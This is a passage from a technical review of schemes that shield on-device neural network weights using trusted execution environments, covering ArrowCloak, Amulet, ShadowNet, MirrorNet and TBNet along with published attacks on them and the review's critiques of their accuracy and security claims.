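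Liu, Ouyang and colleagues matched 99.92% to 100% of the vectors across six combinations of model and task. Their reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. Unlike ArrowMatch, the attack needed no queries, so limiting queries would not stop it.

They also tried a stronger version of ArrowCloak with many secret vectors instead of one. With 64 vectors, the copy of a BERT model still agreed with the original 95.53% of the time. With 512, agreement fell to 48.05%, no better than guessing on this two-class task, although the attack still identified 99.98% of the vectors. That would be decent protection if it required less computation. In a layer with 768 inputs and outputs, correcting for 512 secret vectors takes about a third more multiplications than computing the layer itself, and the TEE would have to do all of them.

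### Reused noise and the limits of cheap disguises

The masks on the inputs can fail too, even if the disguise on the weights is sound. In the two-by-two example, the TEE needed to have already calculated that the mask (7, 1) produces 20 and 75. This calculation takes as much work as the layer itself and must be repeated for every new mask. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, describe a common shortcut in which the TEE stores a small, fixed set of masks with their effects and makes each new mask by adding these together in random proportions.

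Such masks all lie in the small space spanned by the stored ones. An attacker who watches enough exchanges can map this space and separate the noise from the data. Saini and colleagues used this to break TransLinkGuard, recovering the secrets of one layer of the language model LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. Their attack exploits the protocol and doesn't require a public model from which the protected one was fine-tuned, so training from scratch would not prevent it.

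They list ShadowNet among the systems that mask, offload and restore in this way, but they did not demonstrate the confidentiality attack on it. ShadowNet is designed to use entirely fresh masks, which would avoid the problem but require extra time and storage. In Sun and colleagues' tests with MobileNet, a small image network, preparing masks for 100 pictures took 97 seconds, and each set occupied about 37 MB.

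A more general explanation for these failures comes from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. They show that the weight disguises in several prominent schemes are combinations of four operations:

- shuffling the columns of the weight matrix
- scaling the columns
- adding a sparse mask, which changes only a few entries
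- adding a low-rank mask, which is built from a few vectors, as in ArrowCloak

Designers chose these operations because the TEE can undo them quickly. A random mask R over the whole matrix would hide the weights very well, but to remove its effect on the output for an input X, the TEE would have to compute XR, which is as much work as the original XW. The four operations are quick to undo because they have a simple structure, but that structure leaks information about the weights, and no combination of them hides the columns completely. Shuffling and scaling preserve directions, a sparse mask leaves most of each column intact, and a low-rank mask affects only the few directions it is built from.

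Zhou and colleagues turned this into an attack that works on ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, a 2025 design with a low-rank mask. The attack also undermines the standard precaution, used in many schemes, of changing the secret numbers from time to time. The underlying weights stay the same, so each change gives the attacker another disguised version of them to compare with the earlier ones.

Their own extension adds two operations that mix columns and disturb rows as well. It brought surrogates down to the black-box level on average. They tested it only against their existing attack, which they did not adapt to the new defence, and they do not claim that it is secure in general. That caution seems right given how ArrowCloak fared.

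### Amulet

*Amulet* avoids the TEE's bottleneck by leaving the disguise on from one layer to the next. It multiplies the input X and the weights W by dense secret matrices:

X′ = PXQ₀ and W′ = Q₀⁻¹WQ₁.

When the REE multiplies the disguised input by the altered weights, Q₀ and its inverse cancel, leaving P(XW)Q₁. This is the correct output, XW, disguised in a form that the next layer's weights have been altered to accept. The TEE disguises the input at the start and removes the disguise at the end, so one inference needs only two exchanges with the TEE, regardless of the number of layers.

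ReLU would normally give wrong results on the disguised values, because it does not commute with dense mixing. So before each ReLU, the REE uses prepared matrices to convert the disguise into a larger one that only shuffles the values and multiplies them by positive numbers. ReLU works correctly on these values, and the REE then converts them back.

On a laptop with Intel's SGX and an Nvidia GPU, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected inference on the GPU. It was 8 to 9 times faster than running the whole network in the TEE, and its predictions matched the original model's. It needs more storage, especially for deep networks. ResNet-18 grew from 43 to 56 MB, and ResNet-152 from 223 to 677 MB. The TEE must also prepare fresh random material for every inference, which took 0.006 seconds for ResNet-18 and 0.72 seconds for a small GPT-2. The speed comparisons above exclude this time,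 on the assumption that the device does the preparation while idle.

The security claim is that the exposed data provably carry no information about the original weights, however many inputs an attacker tries. This seems overstated for the non-linear steps. The values before a ReLU reach the REE shuffled and multiplied by positive numbers, so an attacker there can at least count what share of them is negative, though that alone would not reveal the weights.

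The 2026 attacks leave open whether Amulet is secure. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues exploit a shared mask, which Amulet doesn't have, and Saini and colleagues exploit reused noise, whereas Amulet calls for new masks each time. The four operations that Zhou and colleagues analyse don't include Amulet's dense mixing on both sides either. The case for Amulet's security therefore rests mainly on its own proof, and ArrowCloak's failure is a good reason to have independent cryptographers check that proof.

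### What the disguise costs

In most of these designs, apart from Amulet, the disguise adds work at every layer. An early version of ShadowNet needed 44 world switches to classify one picture with ResNet-44. The final version, on a HiKey 960 board, added 5 to 451 milliseconds per picture, or 0.6 to 1.6 times the original running time. MobileNet took an extra 252 milliseconds, about 200 of which were spent loading new masks into the TEE.

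The memory savings varied just as much. MiniVGG, another small image network, needed 4 MB in the TEE instead of at least 44 MB, but MobileNet still needed 48 MB, down from 61 MB. Sun and colleagues had to raise the board's secure memory from 16 to 64 MB. Access to the GPU is the main reason for disguising weights, but it shortened ShadowNet's running time by only 2% to 9%, partly because the board's GPU was weak and partly because the work kept switching between the two processors.

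A better GPU does not remove the problem. On a desktop computer with SGX, ArrowCloak ran 2.83 times faster than a network wholly inside the TEE, but the GPU's computation took just 16% of its time. Data transfer took 20%, and the TEE spent the other 64% on non-linear steps and on restoring results. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the same dilemma for language models, where frequent exchanges with the TEE slow the schemes that have security guarantees, and the efficient schemes are insecure.

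Much of this work is needed only because the TEE has to send feature maps back to the REE. If feature maps could stay in the TEE once they entered it, the TEE would not have to mask them. The exposed weights would also need no disguise if they were of little use on their own.

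## How do two parallel branches keep results inside the TEE?

In an ordinary network, each layer's output is the next layer's input, so a protected layer has to send its result back to the REE unless all the layers after it are protected too. To avoid this, the developer trains a two-branch substitute and ships it in place of the original model. The two branches run side by side. The exposed branch runs in the REE and never needs a result from the TEE, while the secure branch runs in the TEE and gives the final answer. Training a new model also lets the developer make the exposed branch perform badly on its own.

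### Bident networks

Lin, Fang and Shi (2020), working at Huawei, proposed an early design of this kind in *Bident Structure for Neural Network Model Protection*. The idea comes from secret sharing, a cryptographic method for splitting a secret into pieces that are useless separately. To share the digit 7 between two people, a dealer picks a random digit, such as 4, gives it to the first person, and gives the difference, 3, to the second. Adding the two digits (and dropping any tens) recovers the 7, but neither person can learn anything about it from their own piece.

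In a bident network, the secret is the model and the pieces are two sub-networks. Both receive the same image, and they exchange nothing until a merge layer in the TEE combines their outputs and passes them on to the final layer. Lin and colleagues tried four ways of merging. If the exposed half outputs (4, 0) and the secure half outputs (1, 3), the results are:

- concatenation: (4, 0, 1, 3)
- multiplication: (4, 0)
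- maximum: (4, 3)
- average: (2.5, 1.5)

They worried that the exposed half might largely determine the answer and so reveal too much. They suggested the last three operations because these let both halves influence the result, but these operations don't guarantee a balance. With the maximum, the secure half has no effect if the exposed half's numbers are always larger.

Lin and colleagues tested the design on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. Their ordinary network reached 99% accuracy after 10 passes through the training data, and all eight bident networks reached at least 99% after 10 to 27 passes. Four of the eight had a smaller half in the TEE. When the researchers removed more layers from the secure half, accuracy fell below their 99% target, probably because the halves are kept apart and the secure half has to extract its own features from the raw image.

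The experiments show that such a network can be trained, but not that it protects the model. Lin and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the exposed half alone or run the network on a device, and they left for future work the question of how much the exposed half reveals. The analogy with secret sharing is also loose, because a random digit contains no information about the secret, whereas the exposed half contains trained weights. MNIST images are so easy to classify that a thief could probably get a good classifier by attaching a new final layer to the exposed half.

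### MirrorNet's two branches

In MirrorNet, the exposed branch helps the secure branch at almost every layer, so the secure branch can be much smaller. The exposed branch, which Liu and colleagues call BackboneNet, has the same architecture as the original model. The secure branch, the Companion Partial Monitor, has the same types of layers but only one to four channels in each convolution. It starts from the output of the first exposed layer, so it has no counterpart to that layer.

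Liu and colleagues illustrate the process with a small network that has two exposed convolutions and a dense layer. This example uses illustrative sizes and omits biases, ReLU and pooling (a step that shrinks feature maps). The input is a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, there are ten classes, and the secure branch has four channels.

1. The REE applies the first exposed convolution to the image. This gives 64 channels of 28 by 28 numbers.
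2. The REE copies four of these channels into the shared buffer and calls the TEE. It sends 3,136 numbers out of 50,176.
3. The TEE applies its own small convolution to the four channels. It keeps the result, four channels of 24 by 24, in secure memory.
4. The REE applies the second exposed convolution to all 64 channels from step 1, which gives 64 channels of 24 by 24.
5. The REE sends four of these new channels to the TEE.
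6. The TEE adds them, number by number, to the result it stored in step 3. It feeds the sum into its own dense layer and stores the ten scores that come out.
7. The REE runs the exposed dense layer on its full feature map and sends the resulting ten scores to the TEE.
8. The TEE adds the two sets of scores and returns the label with the highest total.

The additions in step 6 work only if the two feature maps have the same shape. The secure convolution must therefore use the same kernel size, padding and stride as its exposed counterpart, and the REE must send as many channels as the secure convolution produces. The number of channels is the main thing a developer can vary.

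Cutting the channels removes many weights because a convolution's weight count is proportional to its input channels times its output channels. In this example, the second exposed convolution has 102,400 weights and its secure counterpart has 400. The entire secure branch has about 5% as many weights as the exposed branch, and most of the secure branch's weights are in its dense layer.

### What one-way transfer protects against

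Feature maps in MirrorNet travel only from the REE to the TEE. The processor still switches back to the REE after each call, but the TEE returns no data until the final label. The attacker can see everything the secure branch receives, so if the TEE also returned its results, a single image might be enough to reveal the secure convolution. Each of its output channels depends on 100 weights, and the image would supply 576 equations for them, one for each position in the 24 by 24 grid.

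Unlike ShadowNet, MirrorNet sends no feature maps out of the TEE, so it has none to mask. The feature maps entering the TEE don't need encryption because the attacker can already compute them from the exposed weights.

In *Graph in the Vault*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) adopted one-way transfer, which they credit to MirrorNet, for networks that process graphs, such as the links between products in a recommender system. They also keep the class scores inside the TEE and return only a label, because earlier research had shown that scores can reveal which examples were in the training data and which items in the graph are linked.

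One-way transfer protects against an attacker who only observes the REE, but one who controls it can also change the data in the shared buffers. Suppose the secure branch's scores for two classes are 0 and 2. The attacker submits the same image repeatedly, replacing the exposed scores in step 7 with invented ones. If the attacker sends 1.9 and 0, the TEE returns the second label; with 2.1 and 0, it returns the first. This tells the attacker that the hidden scores differ by about 2, and more tries could give a more precise estimate.

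With ten classes, the attacker could do the same for each pair by sending very low scores for the other eight. In principle, the attacker can use the TEE's labels to work out the differences between its hidden scores, which could help them reconstruct the secure branch. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this tampering. Limiting the number of calls would slow the attack, but the TEE can't easily recognise invented scores without running the exposed branch itself.

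### Why joint training can leave the exposed branch weak

Liu and colleagues train both branches together from random weights. They don't start the exposed branch from a public model because they want the secure branch to matter more. Developers therefore lose the head start that a public model gives.

The training procedure is otherwise ordinary. It uses cross-entropy, a standard measure of error that is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Let *e* be the exposed branch's scores and *s* the secure branch's. The network turns their sum into probabilities *p*, and training corrects both branches by the same amount:

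∂L/∂e = ∂L/∂s = p − y,

where *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The correction depends only on the sum *e* + *s*. Once the sum is right, training has little reason to improve either branch, however poor one of them may be alone.

Suppose there are two classes and the first is correct. The exposed branch gives them scores of 1 and 3, and the secure branch gives them 5 and 0. The totals are 6 and 3, so the network gives the correct class a 95% probability and training changes the weights little. The exposed branch alone would give it only 12% and choose the wrong label.

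Research has documented the same effect in ensembles, which are groups of networks whose outputs are combined, usually by averaging. Liu and colleagues describe MirrorNet as an unusually shaped ensemble. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles trained jointly with ensembles whose members were trained separately. In the joint ensembles, the members' outputs were often shifted in opposite directions, so that the errors cancelled out. The members performed poorly alone, and removing a few of them greatly increased the ensemble's error.

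Poor performance by individual members is a drawback for most purposes, and the jointly trained ensembles were also less accurate as a whole. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 62.74% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when trained jointly and 68.10% when trained separately. MirrorNet makes use of this drawback because a developer wants the network left in the REE to perform poorly alone.

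But nothing in joint training favours a weak exposed branch. In the two-class example, the training error would be the same if the exposed branch gave scores of 6 and 3 and the secure branch gave zeros. The exposed branch would then determine the prediction alone, and a thief could copy it.

### Is the substitute as accurate as the original?

Liu and colleagues argue that a MirrorNet model can always be at least as accurate as its exposed branch. If every weight in the secure branch is zero, its scores are zero too, so the final sum equals the exposed branch's scores and the label is the same. The argument is correct, but it only shows that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

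This argument also guarantees little accuracy when the protection works. With LeNet-5, a small early image network, on MNIST, the exposed branch of the four-channel version was only 40.5% accurate, so the guaranteed accuracy for the whole model is only 40.5%. A more useful version of the argument uses the fact that the exposed branch has the original's architecture. If that branch had the original's weights and the secure weights were zero, the substitute would compute exactly what the original did. The substitute therefore has enough capacity to match the original, though these weights would expose the whole model.

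The experiments are better evidence. Liu and colleagues trained 28 substitute models, using LeNet-5 on three datasets and four VGG networks on CIFAR-10. Every substitute was more accurate than its exposed branch. Accuracy ranged from 1.1 percentage points below the original model's to 1.5 points above, so legitimate users lose almost no accuracy on these fairly easy tasks.

### The accuracy gap shrinks in larger networks

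Liu and colleagues measure protection by the accuracy gap, which is the substitute's accuracy minus the exposed branch's accuracy when run alone. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with gaps in percentage points.

| Original model | Original accuracy | Gap, 1 channel | Gap, 2 channels | Gap, 3 channels | Gap, 4 channels | Exposed branch alone, 4 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 62.8% | 23.1 | 25.5 | 26.1 | 27.3 | 35.8% |
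| VGG-6 | 85.0% | 1.2 | 5.1 | 16.2 | 22.8 | 63.3% |
| VGG-7 | 91.3% | 0.2 | 4.3 | 10.4 | 18.6 | 73.3% |
| VGG-11 | 92.1% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 79.7% |
| VGG-16 | 94.6% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 86.1% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 18.6-point gap for VGG-7, along with an added running time of only 0.99%. With one channel, the gap for the same network was 0.2 points, so a thief who copied the exposed branch would get practically the whole model. More channels widened the gap for every network in the table.

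The gap also shrank steadily as the networks grew. With four channels in the secure branch, VGG-16's exposed branch was 86.1% accurate alone, slightly better than an unprotected VGG-6. A thief would lose some accuracy but still have a useful classifier. This is a serious limitation because larger networks need a split most. They are the hardest to fit in the TEE and usually cost more to train.

A likely reason is that four channels are a much smaller fraction of a large network. The widest layers of a standard VGG-16 have 512 channels, so the secure branch has less than 1% as many. An exposed branch that large can learn the task with little help from the secure branch.

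Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019) observed something similar in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*. When they jointly trained several large image classifiers as an ensemble, one member performed well alone while the others performed poorly. This did not happen in an ensemble of 256 tiny networks. In MirrorNet, the exposed branch is much larger and so seems more likely to dominate, which would be the worst outcome for protection. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because their ensemble members were equal in size and didn't exchange feature maps.

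More than four channels might restore the gap for large networks. For VGG-16, adding the fourth channel raised the gap from 2.5 to 8.6 points. But the number of weights in the secure convolutions grows with the square of the number of channels, so eight channels would need four times as many weights as four. Liu and colleagues didn't test more than four channels, and they report a single result for each setting, without showing how much the gap would vary if they retrained the same network.

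Another approach is to limit how much the exposed branch can learn. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe FakeNN, a 2024 two-network design that does this. Its secure network compensates by giving more weight to the most informative channels. This at least addresses the right problem, since ordinary joint training puts no such limit on the exposed branch.

### What the accuracy gap leaves out

The accuracy gap shows what happens if a thief copies the exposed branch and uses it unchanged. A more capable thief would train it further. The MirrorNet paper argues that this thief would have to retrain the branch from scratch, and it counts an attack that requires this as a failure. But the thief could start from the exposed weights, which already produce features that help the complete model classify images accurately and may be a much better starting point than random weights.

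To criticise earlier designs, Liu and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, removed the last dense layer as if it were hidden in the TEE, and put a randomly initialised layer in its place. Training with 1% of the dataset restored the original accuracy within 20 epochs. They report no such test on MirrorNet's exposed branch, where a thief would have every layer and would only need to adjust them.

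Some adjustments could be simple. If the secure branch tends to add about 5 to the score of one class, the thief can add 5 as well. With ten classes, the thief has to find ten numbers, which might take only a few labelled images. Jeffares and colleagues found that constant shifts of this kind typically accounted for about half of the disagreement among members of their jointly trained ensembles. Those ensembles predicted quantities instead of classes, so the proportion may be different in MirrorNet. Still, a gap of 18.6 points could shrink considerably after a little training, and the published results don't show by how much.

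MirrorNet also reveals the original architecture, because the exposed branch is a full-size copy of it with different weights. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), all four of whom also worked on MirrorNet, raise this objection in *TBNet*. They point out that a thief with enough data can train the architecture to high accuracy without using any of the exposed weights.

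## How does TBNet turn a trained model into a two-branch substitute?

Liu, Zhou and colleagues designed TBNet to hide the original model's architecture as well as its weights. They set four requirements. A thief who trains or fine-tunes the exposed branch should not get a model about as accurate as the original, and nothing in the REE should reveal the layers inside the TEE. The substitute should stay about as accurate as the original, and its secure branch should need little memory and computation.

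TBNet keeps MirrorNet's one-way transfer. But instead of random weights and a narrow secure branch, the developer starts with the trained original and two full-size branches, then shrinks both by pruning, which means removing the least useful channels. The procedure has six steps:

1. Build two branches with the original model's architecture.
2. Train them together.
3. Read the batch-normalisation weight γ of every channel in both branches.
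4. Add up the weights of matching channels.
5. Prune the channels with the lowest sums from both branches, then retrain. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until accuracy has fallen too far.
6. Return the exposed branch to its state before the last round of pruning, so that the two branches differ.

### Two full-size branches

The exposed branch starts as the original model, including its weights. The secure branch has the same layers and number of channels. Both branches take the image as input, unlike in MirrorNet.

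Let *h*ᵢ be the exposed branch's feature map after layer *i*, and *s*ᵢ the feature map that the secure branch passes on. If *F*ᵢ and *G*ᵢ are the exposed and secure versions of the layer, then

*h*ᵢ = *F*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ₋₁)

*s*ᵢ = *G*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ₋₁) + *h*ᵢ,

where *h*₀ and *s*₀ are both the input image. Suppose that at some position the exposed layer outputs 2 and the secure layer outputs 5. The next secure layer then receives 7, while the next exposed layer receives 2.

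Both branches start with the same architecture so that their feature maps match in shape. The REE sends every channel to the TEE. The first layer of a typical VGG network for CIFAR images has 64 channels of 32 by 32, so the TEE receives 65,536 numbers from it. MirrorNet with four channels would send 4,096.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues do not specify the secure branch's starting weights, which affect what training has to do. If the developer copies the original's weights into the secure branch too, both branches compute the same feature map in the first layer, and their sum is twice the original feature map. Batch normalisation in the next secure layer cancels the factor of two, and the same happens in every later layer, so the substitute works roughly as well as the original before any training. If the secure branch starts with random weights, it adds noise to correct feature maps, and training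 has to correct for that noise. Random weights seem more likely, because the paper describes the next step as moving knowledge into the secure branch.

### Training the branches together

The developer trains both branches at once to reduce the loss

L = Σ l(f(x, W_R, W_T), y) + λ Σ g(γ_R + γ_T).

The symbols mean the following:

- x is a training image and y its correct label. The first sum covers all the training examples.
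- W_R and W_T are the weights of the exposed branch (R for REE) and the secure branch (T for TEE).
- f is the whole two-branch network, whose output comes from the secure branch.
- l is cross-entropy, the measure of error that MirrorNet also uses.
- γ_R and γ_T are the batch-normalisation weights of two matching channels. The second sum covers all such pairs.
- g takes the absolute value, which makes the second term an L1 penalty.
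- λ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Zhou and colleagues use 0.0001.

(One sentence in the paper describes the error as the difference between the exposed branch's results and the labels. This seems to be a slip, since the formula uses both branches.)

The penalty prepares the network for pruning. It comes from network slimming, which *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced for ordinary networks with one branch. An L1 penalty pushes large and small weights towards zero with the same force. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ at 0.0001, each training step lowers a positive γ by 0.00001 unless the first term of the loss pushes it back up. It does this for useful channels, because shrinking them would increase the error. The other channels drift towards zero, and the developer can then remove them with little loss of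 accuracy.

Network slimming penalises the absolute value of each γ separately, whereas TBNet's formula penalises the absolute value of the sum γ_R + γ_T. The two penalties are equal when both weights are positive. But if γ_R is 0.8 and γ_T is −0.8, TBNet's penalty is zero even though both channels vary strongly with the input. The pair would also be among the first pruned, because pruning ranks channels by the same sum. Such cases may be rare, since batch-normalisation weights normally start out positive, but taking the absolute values separately would avoid the problem.

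A more important gap, which TBNet shares with MirrorNet, is that no term in the loss makes the exposed branch less accurate when run alone. The penalty does not help, since it pushes γ_R and γ_T down equally when their sum is positive. This matters more in TBNet because the exposed branch starts as a working copy of the model the developer wants to protect, so its accuracy will fall only if training happens to change it enough.

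### Pruning both branches with one mask

After joint training, the secure branch is still as large as the original model, so the developer has not yet saved any secure memory. Each round of pruning then works as follows:

1. Count the channels in one branch. Call the total N.
2. For each channel, add γ_R and γ_T to get a composite weight.
3. Sort the N composite weights and set a threshold that separates the lowest 10% from the rest.
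4. Make a list, called a mask, with a 1 for each channel above the threshold and a 0 for each of the others.
5. Remove every channel marked 0 from both branches. This also removes the kernels that produce the channel, its batch-normalisation parameters and the weights that the next layer applies to it.
6. Retrain the smaller network to recover lost accuracy.
7. If the remaining drop in accuracy is within a preset budget, start another round. Otherwise, undo this round and stop.

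Each round removes 10% of the remaining channels, so a network with 1,000 channels shrinks to 900, then 810, and after five rounds to about 590. The number of weights falls faster because a convolution loses both input and output channels. Removing 10% of every layer's channels removes about 19% of a convolution's weights.

Experiments with network slimming suggest that this kind of pruning can remove much of a network. Liu, Li and colleagues pruned 70% of the channels in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, which removed 88.5% of its weights. After retraining, the network's error was 6.20%, slightly lower than the original 6.34%. When they pruned the network repeatedly, by half each time, the error stayed below 6.6% for four rounds, then rose to 7.73% in the fifth and 9.70% in the sixth. TBNet's accuracy budget is meant to stop pruning before such a rise.

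The threshold applies to the whole network, so some layers lose far more channels than others. In one of the slimmed VGG networks, the second layer lost two of its 64 channels, while most of the deeper layers lost 480 of their 512. Liu, Li and colleagues found that a global threshold could remove an entire layer, which would destroy a network like VGG. When they pruned repeatedly, they let no layer lose more than half its channels in a round. Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe no such limit. Removing only 10% at a time makes losing an entire layer less likely, but the losses add up over many rounds.

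The pruning mask removes the channels that matter least to the combined network, and the retraining afterwards is meant to restore accuracy. In their survey, Tsiatsikas and colleagues misleadingly describe the pruning as a way to make the exposed branch useless to an attacker. Pruning may still hurt the exposed branch if it removes channels that only this branch relied on.

### A layer with five channels

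Suppose one layer has five channels in each branch, and the developer prunes one channel per round for two rounds. For simplicity, assume retraining between rounds leaves the batch-normalisation weights unchanged.

| Channel | Exposed weight | Secure weight | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | Stays in both branches |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Leaves both branches in round 1 |
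| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | Stays in both branches |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Stays in both branches |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Leaves both branches in round 2, then returns to the exposed branch |

Channel 2 has the lowest sum, so it is pruned first. Channel 5 has the lowest sum of the remaining four and is pruned next, which leaves both branches with channels 1, 3 and 4. The developer then rolls the exposed branch back by one round, which restores channel 5. The exposed branch now has four channels and the secure branch has three.

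When someone uses the finished model, the REE computes channels 1, 3, 4 and 5 and sends them to the TEE. The TEE adds its own versions of channels 1, 3 and 4 to the matching incoming channels and discards channel 5. The secure branch therefore needs a list of which incoming channels to use, and this list stays in secure memory.

The example also shows why the developer adds the weights instead of pruning each branch separately. If each branch were pruned by its own weights, the exposed branch would lose channels 2 and 4, and the secure branch would lose channels 2 and 5. The exposed branch would then have no channel 4 to add to the secure branch, where channel 4 has the highest weight.

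### What the rollback changes

TBNet can undo a round of pruning at two points. For example, if the fifth round exceeds the accuracy budget, the developer undoes it in both branches, returning them to their state after round four. The final rollback then returns only the exposed branch to its state after round three, while the secure branch stays at round four.

With 10% pruning, the exposed branch ends up with about 11% more channels than the secure branch, regardless of the number of earlier pruning rounds. The extra channels may be spread unevenly, with some layers having the same width in both branches. Liu, Zhou and colleagues intend this difference to prevent an attacker from inferring the secure architecture from the exposed one, though both branches still have matching layers in the same order.

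According to the TBNet paper, the rollback also recovers some accuracy because it gives the exposed branch more weights. The extra channels can help even though the TEE discards them. In the example, channel 5 still feeds the next exposed layer, and the TEE uses most of that layer's output.

But the rollback restores the exposed branch's old weights along with its old channels. The secure branch has since been retrained once more with a different version of the exposed branch, so the two final branches were never trained together. The paper mentions no retraining after the rollback and does not compare accuracy before and after the rollback. The mismatch is probably harmless if the last retraining changed the weights only slightly. A developer could measure the accuracy again and, if it has dropped, retrain the secure branch while holding the exposed branch fixed.

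### Settings and skip connections

Liu, Zhou and colleagues built four substitutes, one for each combination of network (VGG18 or ResNet-20) and dataset (CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100). They trained with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell to a tenth of its value every 100 epochs. Momentum was 0.9 and weight decay was 0.0001.

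TBNet uses the same penalty strength for VGG and ResNet-20. Liu, Li and colleagues had earlier tried several values and chosen 0.0001 for VGG and 0.00001 for ResNet, so TBNet's penalty may be stronger than ideal for ResNet-20.

Three of the substitutes were 0.57 to 1.54 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and VGG18 on CIFAR-100 was 0.96 points more accurate. The method therefore meets its accuracy requirement on these tasks, but it would be hard to reproduce exactly because the paper omits the size of the accuracy budget, the number of pruning rounds and the final width of each layer. The paper also doesn't list the layers of VGG18, which is not one of the standard VGG sizes (11, 13, 16 or 19 layers).

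ResNet-20 has skip connections, which TBNet keeps in the secure branch but leaves out of the exposed branch. A skip connection adds a block's input to the output of the block's layers, so the layers only have to compute a correction. If the input is 10 and the layers output 0.5, the block passes on 10.5 with the skip connection and 0.5 without it.

The missing connections damage the exposed branch from the start, whether or not any knowledge is transferred. Joint training can adapt the exposed weights to their absence, but only as far as this helps the combined network. The exposed ResNet-20 was much weaker on its own than the exposed VGG18. However, a thief who recognised the network as a ResNet could try putting the connections back.

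Skip connections also complicate pruning. A block can add its input to its output only if both have the same channels. *PruneNet* (Khetan and Karnin, 2020) therefore removes the same channels from all layers joined by skip connections. Liu, Li and colleagues instead keep the channels and add a step that selects which ones each layer uses. TBNet's published algorithm evaluates each channel separately, so one layer could lose channel 2 while the layer it connects to keeps it. The ResNet-20 experiments must have handled this mismatch, but the paper does not explain how.

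### How well batch-normalisation weights measure importance

A channel's γ is a better measure of its importance than the size of its kernel weights, because normalisation cancels any change in the weights' overall scale. Ye, Lu and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) that normalisation also makes channels in different layers comparable, which a global threshold requires.

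Khetan and Karnin point out a problem with such comparisons. Suppose a developer halves γ and the shift β for every channel in a layer. The layer's output is half as large, but batch normalisation in the next layer scales it back up, so the network's predictions don't change. Yet all the channels in the first layer now look half as important, and a global threshold might prune them before less useful channels elsewhere. For the same reason, training can reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking a whole layer evenly, without identifying which channels the network doesn't need.

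Khetan and Karnin avoid this by starting with a trained network and freezing its convolution weights and normalisation statistics while they apply the penalty, so a smaller γ actually weakens the channel. TBNet trains everything at once, as network slimming does. Network slimming's good results suggest that this often works in practice, but TBNet may keep some channels it doesn't need.

*Operation-Aware Soft Channel Pruning using Differentiable Masks* (2020) shows that a channel with a large γ can still contribute almost nothing because of its shift β. If γ is 0.5 and β is −2, the channel's normalised value must exceed 4 for the result to be positive. For normally distributed values, this happens about three times in 100,000. ReLU sets all other results to zero, but a ranking based on γ would still place this channel above an active one with a γ of 0.3.

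TBNet's composite weight also assumes that the two branches reinforce each other. Suppose the TEE adds the two versions of channel 1 from the example, with weights of 0.9 and 0.3, directly after normalisation. If they rise and fall together, the spread of their sum is 1.2, the same as the composite weight. If they are unrelated, it is √(0.9² + 0.3²), or about 0.95, and if they move in opposite directions, it is 0.6. Adding the weights is simple, but it overstates the importance of pairs that partly cancel out.

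Pruning research has moved on to other measures, though batch-normalisation weights remain in use. *Structure-Aware Automatic Channel Pruning by Searching with Graph Embedding* (2025) criticises network slimming and similar methods for relying on statistics from individual layers and overlooking a channel's role in the whole network. *Compressing CNN models for resource-constrained systems by channel and layer pruning* (2025) uses batch-normalisation weights as one of several criteria. For TBNet, a poor channel ranking would mostly mean a larger or less accurate secure branch, and would not in itself expose anything inside the TEE.

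### Where does the knowledge go?

Liu, Zhou and colleagues call the joint training "knowledge transfer". The exposed branch starts with the original model's weights, both branches then change during training, and the secure branch ends up doing part of the work. The "transfer" is the resulting shift in how the branches divide the work. The term often refers to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs, but TBNet's loss includes no such imitation.

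As evidence for this shift, the paper plots the distribution of batch-normalisation weights in each branch after joint training. The weights are lower on average in the exposed branch. Liu, Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the exposed channels now contribute less and that the original model's knowledge is spread over both branches.

The plot does suggest, more narrowly, that the secure branch relies more on its own feature maps than on the incoming ones. When the TEE adds the two feature maps, γ_R and γ_T roughly determine how much each varies, and the exposed branch's weights are lower.

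But a thief would run the exposed branch by itself, and the plot is little guide to how well the branch would work alone. Dividing γ and β by ten throughout one exposed layer would give the TEE a feature map a tenth as strong, and the plot would show much lower weights. The next exposed layer's batch normalisation would cancel the change, so the exposed branch would classify images exactly as well as before. Low weights could therefore mean that the branch has lost knowledge, or only that its signals are weaker.

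The difference between the branches might also have existed before joint training. Batch-normalisation weights start at 1 by default in common software, though Liu, Li and colleagues preferred to start them at 0.5. If the secure branch started with weights of 1 while the exposed branch inherited smaller ones from the original model, the plot would show a gap even if no knowledge had moved. Plotting the weights before joint training as well would help rule this out.

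Running the exposed branch alone is a more direct test. With VGG18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 69.80%, compared with 90.72% for the complete substitute, so it had lost some of the original's ability but kept much of it. Because this measurement comes from the finished model, it combines the effects of joint training, pruning and rollback, and cannot show how much of the loss came from the knowledge transfer.

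### Networks without batch normalisation

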